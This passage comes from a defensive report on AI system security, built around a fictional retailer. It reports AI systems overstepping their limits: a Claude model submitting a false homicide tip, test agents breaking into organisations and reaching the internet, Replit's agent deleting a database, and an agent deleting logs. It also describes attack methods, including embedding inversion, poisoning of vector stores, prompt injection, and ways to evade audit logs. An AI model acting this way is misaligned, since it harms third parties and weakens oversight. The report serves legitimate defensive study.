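| Weaviate | Anonymous access allowed | The usual Docker configuration publishes port 8080 |
| Milvus | Off | The usual Docker configuration publishes port 19530 |

Qdrant warns that self-hosted stores "may be open to everybody on the internet", and Weaviate strongly discourages anonymous access except for development or evaluation. Both companies turn authentication on by default in their paid hosted services. Milvus seems to have left authentication off by default to avoid breaking existing installations. Its design proposal, published by LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts the project, made authentication optional for compatibility with an earlier version.

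Turning authentication on can also go wrong. Milvus creates an administrator account called "root" with the password "Milvus", so a company that enables the login but doesn't change the password is barely safer. In *Anonymous Auth disabled, but still allowing unauthenticated requests*, a thread on Weaviate's forum, a user had set every authentication method to "false" and found that the store still accepted anonymous requests. The code treated a disabled method the same as one that had never been set, so it used the default, which allowed anonymous access.

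Chroma used to offer an optional password, but it rewrote much of its software in March 2025 and dropped the built-in authentication. Chroma Cookbook warns that the old password settings don't secure versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.10. Someone who upgraded and kept the old settings could therefore believe the store still had a password.

### What researchers found in open stores

The clearest count comes from UpGuard (2025), a security company that found 1,170 Chroma servers reachable from the internet in April 2025. It requested a list of collections from each server, then their contents, and 406 servers (35%) returned data.

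Most of that data was trivial, because people had mainly been trying the software out. Several servers held descriptions of flats and hotels in and around India, which any visitor could have got from a chatbot anyway. One held customer-support conversations from a service for online shops. The most serious case exposed personal information about people in Canva's programme for creators. Some of the servers were clearly in regular use, since 32% had at least five collections and one had 4,315.

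UpGuard reports that about a third of exposed Chroma servers allowed anonymous access. The true share may be higher, because UpGuard grouped empty servers with those that refused its request, and an empty server may have no password either. In November 2024, Trend Micro, another security company, found about 240 Chroma servers, of which only around 40 required authentication. It also found just over 70 Weaviate servers that were open and just over 40 that weren't. UpGuard found about five times as many Chroma servers five months later, but the companies may have searched in different ways, so the two surveys don't establish that the number grew that much.

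A few open stores can do considerable damage, even if most are harmless. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*, from August 2024, reported roughly 30 servers with evidence of corporate or private data, including company emails, financial records and job applicants' CVs. Orca Security later found patients' diagnoses and photographs, national identity numbers, facial-recognition records of employees, and working credentials.

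The credentials came from a store that indexed a company's support tickets. Customers had pasted their passwords into tickets to help the support team investigate problems, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. An intruder could find such passwords by querying the store for "password" or "access key", without reading every ticket.

Orca, which sells a product that detects open stores, doesn't say how many it found or how many stores it examined. Its findings are good evidence that open stores can hold very sensitive data, but they don't show how often this happens. The problem persisted in February 2026, when LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) described documents about uranium mining that anyone on the internet could search.

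### Recovering text from embeddings alone

In all these cases the researchers could read the stored text directly. Merrow could instead keep the text elsewhere and store only embeddings and file numbers. A stolen copy would then contain just long lists of numbers, which look meaningless.

Those numbers can reveal a lot. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated recovery as a guessing game. Let φ be the embedding model, x the original text and e = φ(x) the stolen embedding. The attacker looks for a text x̂ that makes

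cos(φ(x̂), e)

as large as possible, where the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Their method, Vec2Text, works in rounds:

1. A trained model makes a first guess at the text from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that Merrow used.
3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer.
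4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

For Leo's review, the first guess might be a vague sentence about a warehouse worker's pay, and later rounds might add his name, his pay band and perhaps the figures. With one widely used embedding model, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words each) exactly. It also recovered 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of short extracts from clinical notes.

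Exact recovery was much rarer for passages of 128 tokens, and many companies use longer chunks. A thief would therefore probably get names and fragments of Merrow's documents, with some errors, and might not know which details were wrong. The attacker would also need to query the right embedding model and train on many examples from it.

Later work has relaxed those requirements. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need new training for each embedding model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues considered a thief who has embeddings but doesn't know which model produced them. They trained a translator that converts embeddings from the unknown model into those of a familiar one, without any matching pairs to learn from. The translated embeddings were enough to infer what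 documents were about and, in some cases, to extract details from them.

Adding a little random noise to each embedding is a possible defence. Morris and colleagues found that it greatly reduced how much text Vec2Text could recover and barely affected search, but they didn't test an attacker who trains on noisy embeddings. Merrow should therefore guard embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. In most open stores, an intruder has little need to recover text from embeddings because the text itself is readable.

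### Changing what the assistant says

Anyone who can search an open store can usually change it too. UpGuard demonstrated this on its own Chroma database by uploading misleading documents and replacing correct ones with documents that sent users to an attacker-controlled site.

Suppose Dana asks the staff assistant which bank account Merrow should use to pay its kettle supplier. An intruder has replaced the supplier's account number in the stored chunk with their own. The assistant retrieves the chunk and repeats the false number. A permission check wouldn't help, because Dana is allowed to read the supplier's file. The original contract in the document system is still correct, but the assistant never reads it.

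The intruder could also insert a prompt injection and wait for a search to retrieve it. Or they could change a chunk's embedding without changing its text, which Legit Security considers extremely hard to identify. For example, if they gave the chunk about Merrow's complaints procedure the embedding of an unrelated topic, searches about complaints would no longer find it, and someone reading the stored text wouldn't see anything wrong.

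Merrow can repair the store by deleting it and indexing the original documents again, but it has to notice the tampering first. It can also make tampering harder by giving each program a different key. Qdrant offers read-only keys and keys limited to a single collection. The staff assistant only searches, so it needs only a read-only key, and the indexing program can have one that permits changes. Somebody who steals the assistant's key can then read Merrow's documents but can't alter them.

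### A password check that ran too late

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in Chroma, CVE-2026-45829, that let an attacker take over some servers even if they had authentication. A program that creates a new collection in Chroma can specify which embedding model to use. If the model is on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, the server downloads it, and some models include their own code.

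Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, explains that Chroma's Python server loaded the model named in a request before checking the caller's credentials. The two steps were five lines apart in the program. An attacker could upload a model containing malicious code and, without a password, send a request that named it. The server downloaded the model and ran the code before rejecting the request. An administrator would see a failed request, but the attacker already controlled the server process and could read its stored documents and any keys it held for other systems.

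The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. It affects the Python server from version 1.0.0, and Tonglet confirmed that version 1.5.8 was still vulnerable. Chroma released version 1.5.9 shortly before the disclosure, but the vulnerability record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) listed no fixed version as of 19 May. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) noted on 21 May that nobody had officially confirmed that 1.5.9 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* records a separate Chroma flaw that affects 1.5.9.

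HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma on 17 February and tried three more times by mid-April. According to Orca Security, an independent researcher had reported the same flaw in November 2025, and Chroma's maintainers didn't respond to repeated attempts to contact them.

Tonglet claimed that 73% of the Chroma servers HiddenLayer found through Shodan were running version 1.0.0 or later. ThaiCERT and Orca both repeated the figure as the share of Chroma servers on the internet running vulnerable versions, but the vulnerable share could be far lower. Chroma's newer server, written in the programming language Rust, doesn't have this flaw, and the standard start command and official Docker images have used it since 1.0.0.

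Companies could protect themselves before any patch existed by following Tonglet's advice to switch to the Rust server, or else to let only trusted machines reach the Python server's port. If Merrow's firewall accepts connections only from the staff assistant and the indexing program, a stranger's request never reaches Chroma, so the order of Chroma's checks doesn't matter. A separate program that asks for a password before passing requests on to Chroma would also block anonymous callers. Akamai, a hosting company, includes password protection when customers install Chroma through its quick-deployment service. Neither the firewall nor the password stops an attacker who has already taken over the staff assistant.

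Before versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, Milvus opened a management port by default that let callers bypass the normal login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026). AhnLab's *Milvus Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-64513)* describes an earlier login bypass, which has also been patched. A strong password did not protect a company from either flaw if strangers could reach the relevant ports. Merrow therefore needs a private network as well as a password. The private network is the more dependable protection when the store's own code is at fault.

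### Moltbook and Lilli

AI products also keep conversations, accounts and instructions in ordinary databases, which can be open in much the same way. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and talk to one another. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that it had been able to read and change all the data on the platform, including 1.5 million of the agents' sign-in tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages.

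Moltbook used Supabase, a hosted service built on PostgreSQL. The code that the website sent to visitors' browsers contained a database key. This is normal for Supabase as long as the developer turns on row-level security. Moltbook hadn't turned it on, so the key gave anyone access to the whole database. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he had AI write all of the site's code. Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook's team and helped them fix it within hours.

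In March 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, reported that its automated agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. Some of the addresses through which programs communicate with Lilli didn't require a login, and one was vulnerable to SQL injection. CodeWall said the flaw gave it access to 46.5 million chat messages and let it rewrite the standing instructions that govern Lilli's answers. An attacker with that access could have changed the advice Lilli gave to McKinsey's consultants without altering any of the documents Lilli searched.

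McKinsey replied that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours, and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person accessed client data or confidential client information. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall's account of what it could reach, because McKinsey was describing only the access its investigators could establish.

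### Did safer defaults help older databases?

MongoDB and Elasticsearch, databases that became popular with web developers before the AI boom, had the same problem. Orca compares open vector stores with what happened in 2017, when researchers and attackers found tens of thousands of MongoDB servers that anyone could use. Attackers emptied many of them and left notes demanding payment for the data's return.

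Both products then changed their defaults. Since version 3.6, released in late 2017, MongoDB has listened only on localhost by default. Elasticsearch's makers had left out authentication because they believed it belonged in the web application. UpGuard says they reversed course because Elasticsearch data leaks were so frequent, and version 8.0 turned authentication on by default in 2022.

There is some evidence that exposure fell. In early 2026 the security company Flare found about 208,500 MongoDB servers reachable from the internet, but only about 3,100 let it in without a password. Attackers had already wiped almost half of those. A drop from tens of thousands of open servers to about 3,100 is large, especially as so many servers remain reachable. But different people made the counts with different methods, and the new default wasn't the only change. The ransom attacks frightened many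 administrators into setting passwords, and more companies now pay a provider to run their databases. A new default also doesn't protect old servers that nobody upgrades. The figures are consistent with safer defaults having helped, but they can't show by how much.

Vector stores could adopt a default that suits both the laptop and the public server. Valkey, an open-source database descended from Redis, has a "protected mode" for servers that listen on all network connections but have no password. Valkey's *Security* explains that such a server answers queries only from its own machine and sends other callers an error. With this default, Merrow's developer could still have built her prototype without a password. When she moved the store to a rented server, the assistant's first search would have failed, and she would have had to set a password or turn the protection off.

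## What is lost when an AI system keeps no usable record?

Merrow has closed its vector store to the internet, but it can't tell whether a stranger read Leo's salary review while the store was open, because nobody logged the queries. McKinsey could report that its investigators had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. The same statement from Merrow would mean very little, because without logs there would be no evidence to find even if someone had read the review.

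### Six questions about 31 refunds

Suppose Merrow's finance team discovers on a Monday that the company paid 31 refunds of £180 over the weekend, all for orders to one delivery address. Each was below the £200 threshold, so no staff member approved them. This happened before Merrow gave the support agent its own identity, when the agent still shared a service account with the staff assistant.

An investigator has six questions, and Merrow's records don't fully answer any of them:

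| Question | What Merrow has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The website's list of customers who signed in | A link from each refund to a ticket |
| Which agent acted? | The name of the shared service account | A separate identity for each agent |
| Under whose authority? | Proof that the account may issue refunds | The person the agent was acting for, and the rule or employee that allowed the refund |
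| What did it retrieve? | Nothing | The orders, messages and documents that the model read |
| Which tools did it call? | The agent's replies to customers | Each call, with its details and result |
| What changed? | The payment provider's list of refunds | The state of each order before and after |

The payment provider's log shows that the shared account issued one of the refunds at 02:14 on Sunday, but either AI system could have used that account. If the support agent was working on 30 tickets at that moment, the time alone doesn't show which of them led to the refund. The agent's replies are not reliable evidence, because a model can tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it.

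The missing retrieval records may do the most harm. If a prompt injection caused the refunds, the hidden instruction could be in a ticket, a note on an order or a web page that the agent opened. Merrow can't remove the instruction without knowing where it is, so the agent may read it again.

Errors are harder to trace when a task involves several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that passes through separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. If the payment is wrong, the agents' fragmented logs make it difficult to work out which one caused the error.

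### A record of Tom's refund

Here is a record that would answer all six questions for the £45 refund on Tom's broken kettle:

| Field | Value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 | When the refund happened |
| Trace ID | 7f3a91 | Which other records belong to the same ticket |
| Requester | Tom, customer 20418, ticket 88213 | Who asked |
| Agent | Support agent, release 4.2, with the model's name and version | Which agent acted, and which version to test for the fault |
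| Authority | Token 5c1e for Tom's orders, with Merrow's refund permission, expiring at 14:11 | Whose rights the agent used |
| Decision | Allowed by refund rule 7, no approval needed | Why the check let the call through |
| Retrieved | Order 51907, version 3; returns policy, version 12, chunk 4 | What the model had read |
| Tool call | Issue refund, order 51907, £45 | What the agent tried to do |
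| Result | Succeeded, payment reference PR-6612 | What the provider did, and where to find it in the provider's log |
| Change | Refunded on order 51907: £0 before, £45 after | What to reverse if the refund was wrong |

The authority field holds only the token's identifier, because anyone who read a working token in the log might be able to use it. The version numbers matter because Merrow may have rewritten its returns policy by the time somebody investigates.

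Conventional code should write every field in the record. The authorisation server can supply the identity of the token's holder, the rule check can supply its decision, and the refund service can supply the amount paid. The record has no field for the agent's reasons, because a model's explanation is also generated text and may not match what led to the call. Merrow should also record the calls it refuses, since forty refused attempts to refund £10,000 would be a useful warning.

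### Joining the steps into a trace

The trace ID is there because several programs handled Tom's refund, and each keeps its own log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a widely used format for connecting such logs. It records each step as a "span", which has its own ID, the ID of the whole trace and the ID of the step that led to it. Tom's refund would produce a tree like this:

- The support agent handles ticket 88213.
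  - The model reads the ticket and requests an order lookup.
  - The lookup tool returns order 51907.
  - The model requests a refund.
  - The refund tool runs.
    - The payment provider receives the request.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these steps and their details standard names, such as "gen_ai.agent.id" for the agent and "gen_ai.tool.name" for the tool, so one monitoring product can read traces from agents that different companies built. The conventions were still in development in 2025, and they covered an agent's actions more fully than who had authorised them. Merrow would have to add its own fields for the refund rule, the approver and the change to the order.

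Engineers mostly use traces to find errors and slow steps, and a sample is often enough for that, but an investigator needs the trace of the particular run that went wrong. If Merrow kept one trace in ten, it could expect to have records of about three of the 31 refunds.

### How files went missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps audit records that resemble Tom's. Microsoft says they cover the user, the agent and its version, the model, and each file or email Copilot accessed, along with the action it took and whether it succeeded. In 2025, however, a user could get a file's contents from Copilot without the file appearing in the log.

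Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found the fault on 4 July 2025, while testing a feature that relied on those records. As he explains in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot normally logged a file when he asked for a summary of it. If he also asked it not to link to the file, the log stayed empty. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read customer contracts unnoticed. Korman first noticed gaps without trying to cause them, so honest users had probably created some too.

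The behaviour suggests that the log depended on which files Copilot linked to in its answer, not on which files it had opened. If so, a user could change the record with a prompt, because the record relied on the model's output. Code that logs each file as the search opens it wouldn't have this weakness.

Korman reported the fault immediately. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed it a year earlier. Copilot's behaviour began to change by 10 July, and on 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. The fix seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test in which the author asked for a summary without a link or reference, and the audit record still listed the files.

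In messages that Korman quotes, Microsoft said it assigns a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of software flaws, when customers need to act to protect themselves, and that Copilot's fix would reach them automatically. It also said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", and Korman accepts that withholding a CVE on that ground was consistent with Microsoft's policy. The policy makes some sense, since administrators use the catalogue to decide what to patch, and here they had nothing to patch.

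Korman argued that customers needed to know anyway, because they use audit logs to investigate incidents, provide evidence in lawsuits and comply with laws such as HIPAA, the American law on health records. He has the better case, because the fix corrected only new records. A customer investigating a leak from June 2025 could still see no Copilot access in the old log and wrongly clear someone. Microsoft could have warned customers about the gap without assigning a CVE. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries, and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1218*, relies entirely on Korman's account.

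### Volume, privacy, outside tools and tampering

Agents produce a lot of text, much of it repeated because an application usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If a conversation grows by 1,000 words a step, ten steps produce 10,000 words of new text, but a log that stores every request in full holds 55,000. Merrow can avoid this repetition by storing each message once and referring to it by number.

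Searching the logs is harder than storing them. The AI company Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would have raised about 48,000 false alarms in addition to the four real cases.

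Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. Suppose Dana asks the staff assistant how sick pay works during cancer treatment. If the log stores her question, any engineer who can read the log learns about her health. A log that stores retrieved text might also contain Leo's salary review, where the document system's permissions don't protect it. Microsoft's audit records identify each prompt and answer by a number, and customers can retrieve the text separately. Merrow could also store the text separately, keep it for 30 days where only two investigators can read it, and keep the rest of the record for a year.

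Good records can also be a burden in court. The law firm Redgrave warns, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, that an opponent in a lawsuit may demand files that a log shows Copilot opened for an employee, even if Copilot used them only briefly.

Some actions happen where Merrow can't record them. When the support agent uses the courier's tool to cancel a delivery, the tool runs on the courier's computers. Merrow can log its request and the reply but not what the tool did in between, such as whether it copied Tom's address elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring boundary. Merrow can keep the courier's reference numbers and require access to the courier's logs by contract. Even a supplier that offers logs may not keep them automatically. Microsoft's records of how staff use other companies' AI applications cost extra, start only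 when the customer turns on billing, and last 180 days.

An agent that can change its own logs can destroy evidence, as in the agencies' example of the insider who had an agent delete firewall logs. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. Merrow's refund service could send each record to separate storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. This protects existing records, but an attacker who takes over the refund service could still send false ones.

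### A false tip that nobody read

Anthropic had a record of a mistake one of its models made in July 2026 but didn't notice it until late September. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

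The model's instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". They didn't forbid submitting forms, and nothing outside the model prevented it from doing so.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones like this until last. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they found the tip in their own records only after that.

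The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic replied that it had told them as soon as it completed its technical review. It had ended the test on the day it found the tip, so it could probably have sent a brief warning then. But the nine days it took to notify the police mattered less than the previous 72 days, when the test was still running.

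Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, although Novaknown points out that the police's spam filter and review rules kept the impact small. Slow reviews can also let a mistake recur. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had read the May transcript promptly, Anthropic might have prevented the August submissions.

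The organisations an AI system breaks into may not notice either. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This restriction works even if nobody reads the transcripts. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that access will stay off until the company's monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

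Monitoring can limit damage if it leads to action quickly enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might not have stopped the false tip, because that test was supposed to have internet access.

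The Philadelphia case also shows a drawback of deleting text early, because Merrow's 30-day rule would have erased the model's message more than a month before anyone looked for it. A company can also meet a control framework's logging requirement without anyone reading the logs.

Merrow's refund service could count the refunds sent to each address, without using a model, and pause after the fifth. When 31 refunds went to one address, this would have limited the loss to £900 instead of £5,580. The rule would sometimes delay refunds to honest customers who share an address, such as students in a hall of residence, so Merrow would need someone on duty at weekends to check the alerts and release the money.

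## Why do control frameworks concentrate on these failures?

Merrow's engineers chose their controls by studying what had gone wrong. They could have found most of them in a control framework, an organised list of safeguards with advice on how to choose, apply and check them. Several organisations have published frameworks for AI systems since 2025. These cover many risks, but limits on access appear repeatedly, and most frameworks also include detailed logging.

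### Who has to follow a framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of controls called SP 800-53. Its fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers human errors and natural disasters as well as attacks. Each control has a code and a title, such as AC-6 for least privilege. An organisation normally starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls that depends on whether a system's failure would do low, moderate or high harm. It can then apply an overlay, which adapts the set to a particular technology or use.

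US federal agencies must apply these controls under FISMA, a law on the security of government information. Companies that run systems for those agencies usually must too. Merrow doesn't have to, because it only sells kitchen appliances to the public. Data protection law requires it to secure customers' personal data but lets it choose suitable controls.

The frameworks written for AI are advisory. Even NIST tells organisations that they don't have to use the AI overlays it is preparing. A contract can still make an advisory framework binding. If a hotel chain required its suppliers to follow one, Merrow would have to comply or lose the chain's order for kettles.

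### The main texts for AI systems

The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest of the short guides. It sorts its advice into eight categories. The first is conventional security, and others include the supply chain, training models to resist malicious input, and monitoring.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies followed in May 2026. Its strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Merrow's support agent makes payments and reads customers' orders, so on a strict reading Merrow shouldn't be running it.

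OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks with advice on reducing each one. It released a list for agents in December 2025 and a new edition of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to help developers enforce OWASP's advice while an agent is running.

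The Center for Internet Security (CIS), another non-profit, has written three companion guides that apply its widely used general controls to language models, agents and MCP. According to the center's *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments*, the guides do this "without introducing a new framework". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, took a similar approach in July 2025 with its AI Controls Matrix, which extends its older matrix for cloud services and contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas.

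### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is also preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI, but as of early December 2026 it has not published the ones for agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers only an outline for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast, for example, when a machine will break down. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, without changing its content, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

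NIST's outline (2026) has five volumes and covers agents last, after predictive AI, generative AI and advice for developers. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026, but the project page lists neither. It expects to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

The outline gives some idea of how the overlays will treat agents. Its notes on AC-6 apply least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. They suggest giving services their own identities instead of shared ones, and limiting each service account to specific data and computing resources. Merrow's shared service account would follow neither suggestion.

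Other work at NIST is further along. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and remedies for them, open for comment until 18 December. NIST builds the overlays by matching the attacks in an earlier edition of that catalogue to controls in SP 800-53. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, runs a separate project on how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. According to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of comments on its first paper and is still asking for more.

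### Controls and tests for the four failures

The table pairs the advice with the closest SP 800-53 controls. All these controls appear in NIST's outline for predictive AI, but NIST hasn't yet said which it will choose for agents. The OWASP column gives the closest risk on OWASP's 2026 list, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports it.

| Failure | Abugharbia and colleagues (SANS) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Nearest OWASP risk | SP 800-53 control | A test an auditor could run |
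|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess agent access | Few tools per agent, with least privilege | The minimum access for the task, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions | Excessive agency | AC-6, Least Privilege | Use the support agent's credential to try to export a test copy of the customer table |
| Retrieval that ignores permissions | ACLs applied in the vector search | An authorisation check on every request | Sensitive information disclosure | AC-3, Access Enforcement | Sign in as Dana, ask for a fact found only in Leo's salary review, and inspect the chunks retrieved |
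| Open vector store | Least privilege for reading and writing, and no anonymous access to AI systems unless absolutely necessary | Authentication of every call from an agent to a service | Vector and embedding weaknesses | CM-6, Configuration Settings; AC-22, Publicly Accessible Content | From outside Merrow's network, request the list of collections without a password |
| Missing logs | Audit and access logs on by default | Records of tools used and information retrieved, which agents can't alter | None | AU-2, Event Logging; AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Pick a refund at random and answer the investigator's six questions from the logs alone |

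The CIS guides cover similar ground, with authorisation for each tool request and a log of each action.

The texts differ most on retrieval and logging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend RAG to reduce a model's factual errors, but they give no specific rule for applying a document's permissions during the search. Merrow would have to derive one from their general advice to authorise every request. OWASP's list has no entry for missing logs, probably because it ranks things that cause harm, and a missing log mostly makes other harm harder to find.

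OWASP's list for agents puts more weight on access. Its second entry is the misuse of legitimate tools, and its third the abuse of identity and privilege. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives excess privilege as one cause of tool misuse. OWASP (2025) says it designed the entries in response to real incidents, including cases where leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope.

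The frameworks also recommend, with less confidence, many controls on the model itself, including adversarial training, filters for prompt injection and limits on what the model may discuss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that rules given to a model are not infallible. If an AI system must never disclose or do something, they advise making sure the model doesn't have access to it.

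### Four reasons for the emphasis

One reason is that an auditor can check these controls and get a clear answer. Prompt injection tests are less conclusive. Suppose an auditor sends Merrow's support agent 300 prompt injections and none works. She can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of similar attacks would succeed. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A new kind of attack might succeed more often. The model might also have behaved differently because it was being tested, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn can happen.

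If the auditor instead finds that the agent's credential doesn't permit exports, that result holds for every ticket, however a customer words it. It stops being true only if somebody changes the permission, gives the agent another credential or finds a flaw in the service that enforces the limit. The six agencies report that existing tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, which they say can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". So there is a good case for auditable controls, especially for an organisation that has to satisfy a regulator or a customer.

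The controls also work with any model. If Merrow replaces the model in its support agent, the engineers have to repeat their injection tests, but a £200 limit in the payment service still applies. This is useful because an AI system's behaviour can shift with every model update, as the Center for Internet Security points out.

How much access is safe may still depend on the model. *Back to the Future*, by two NIST identity specialists, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential and gain more access. A more capable model would presumably be better at this. When Merrow changes models, it can keep its controls, but it should check again for forgotten credentials and unpatched software.

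A third attraction is that existing staff and tools can do much of the work. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives this as a reason for building on SP 800-53, since many organisations already apply its controls and have procedures for checking them. NIST expects to change little for predictive AI. Its outline keeps the basic requirement of all 11 sample controls, adds notes on how each applies to AI and, for one control, recommends when to scan for vulnerabilities. The outline also assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, which includes least privilege.

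Reuse makes these controls cheaper, which is a good reason for Merrow to start with them, but it doesn't show that Merrow's existing procedures are adequate. NIST's identity specialists write that shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled organisations for decades. Those organisations had much the same staff and tools.

Commercial interests may also have influenced the emphasis. CIS wrote its guides with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, and says Astrix's expertise ensured a strong emphasis on identity, authorisation and credentials, the area Astrix works in. But this can't be the whole explanation, because six government agencies with no products to sell give very similar advice.

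The best reason is that the controls limit the harm when someone deceives the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and therefore to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. The same restrictions help when no attacker is involved, as when Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database.

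The 2026 edition was OWASP's first to weigh experts' opinions against a large set of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Victims may also be unable to identify them. Merrow couldn't tell whether an injection caused its 31 refunds, because it had no record of what the agent had read.

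The evidence on excess access is more consistent. Excessive agency, which OWASP attributes mainly to giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity told OWASP that expert judgement matched the incident record most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest here, and a count of incidents doesn't show how many of them tighter permissions would have prevented. Still, Merrow can benefit from restricting the agent's credential without knowing how common prompt injection is.

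Limiting an agent's access does much less to prevent harm it causes within its permissions. A commenter on NIST's article objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". This is why Merrow checks each refund against its rules as well as limiting the agent's token.

### Treating AI security as part of cyber security

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As organisations connect AI to more of their business, it becomes harder to tell which risks come from the AI. Managing AI and other IT risks together lets organisations use methods they already know, such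 as access management, monitoring and incident response.

Merrow's failures support this. The open vector store was a misconfigured database, and the network engineers who already scanned Merrow's other servers were best able to find it. If Merrow had given AI security to a separate team of machine-learning specialists, that team might have spent its time on the model and never checked the port.

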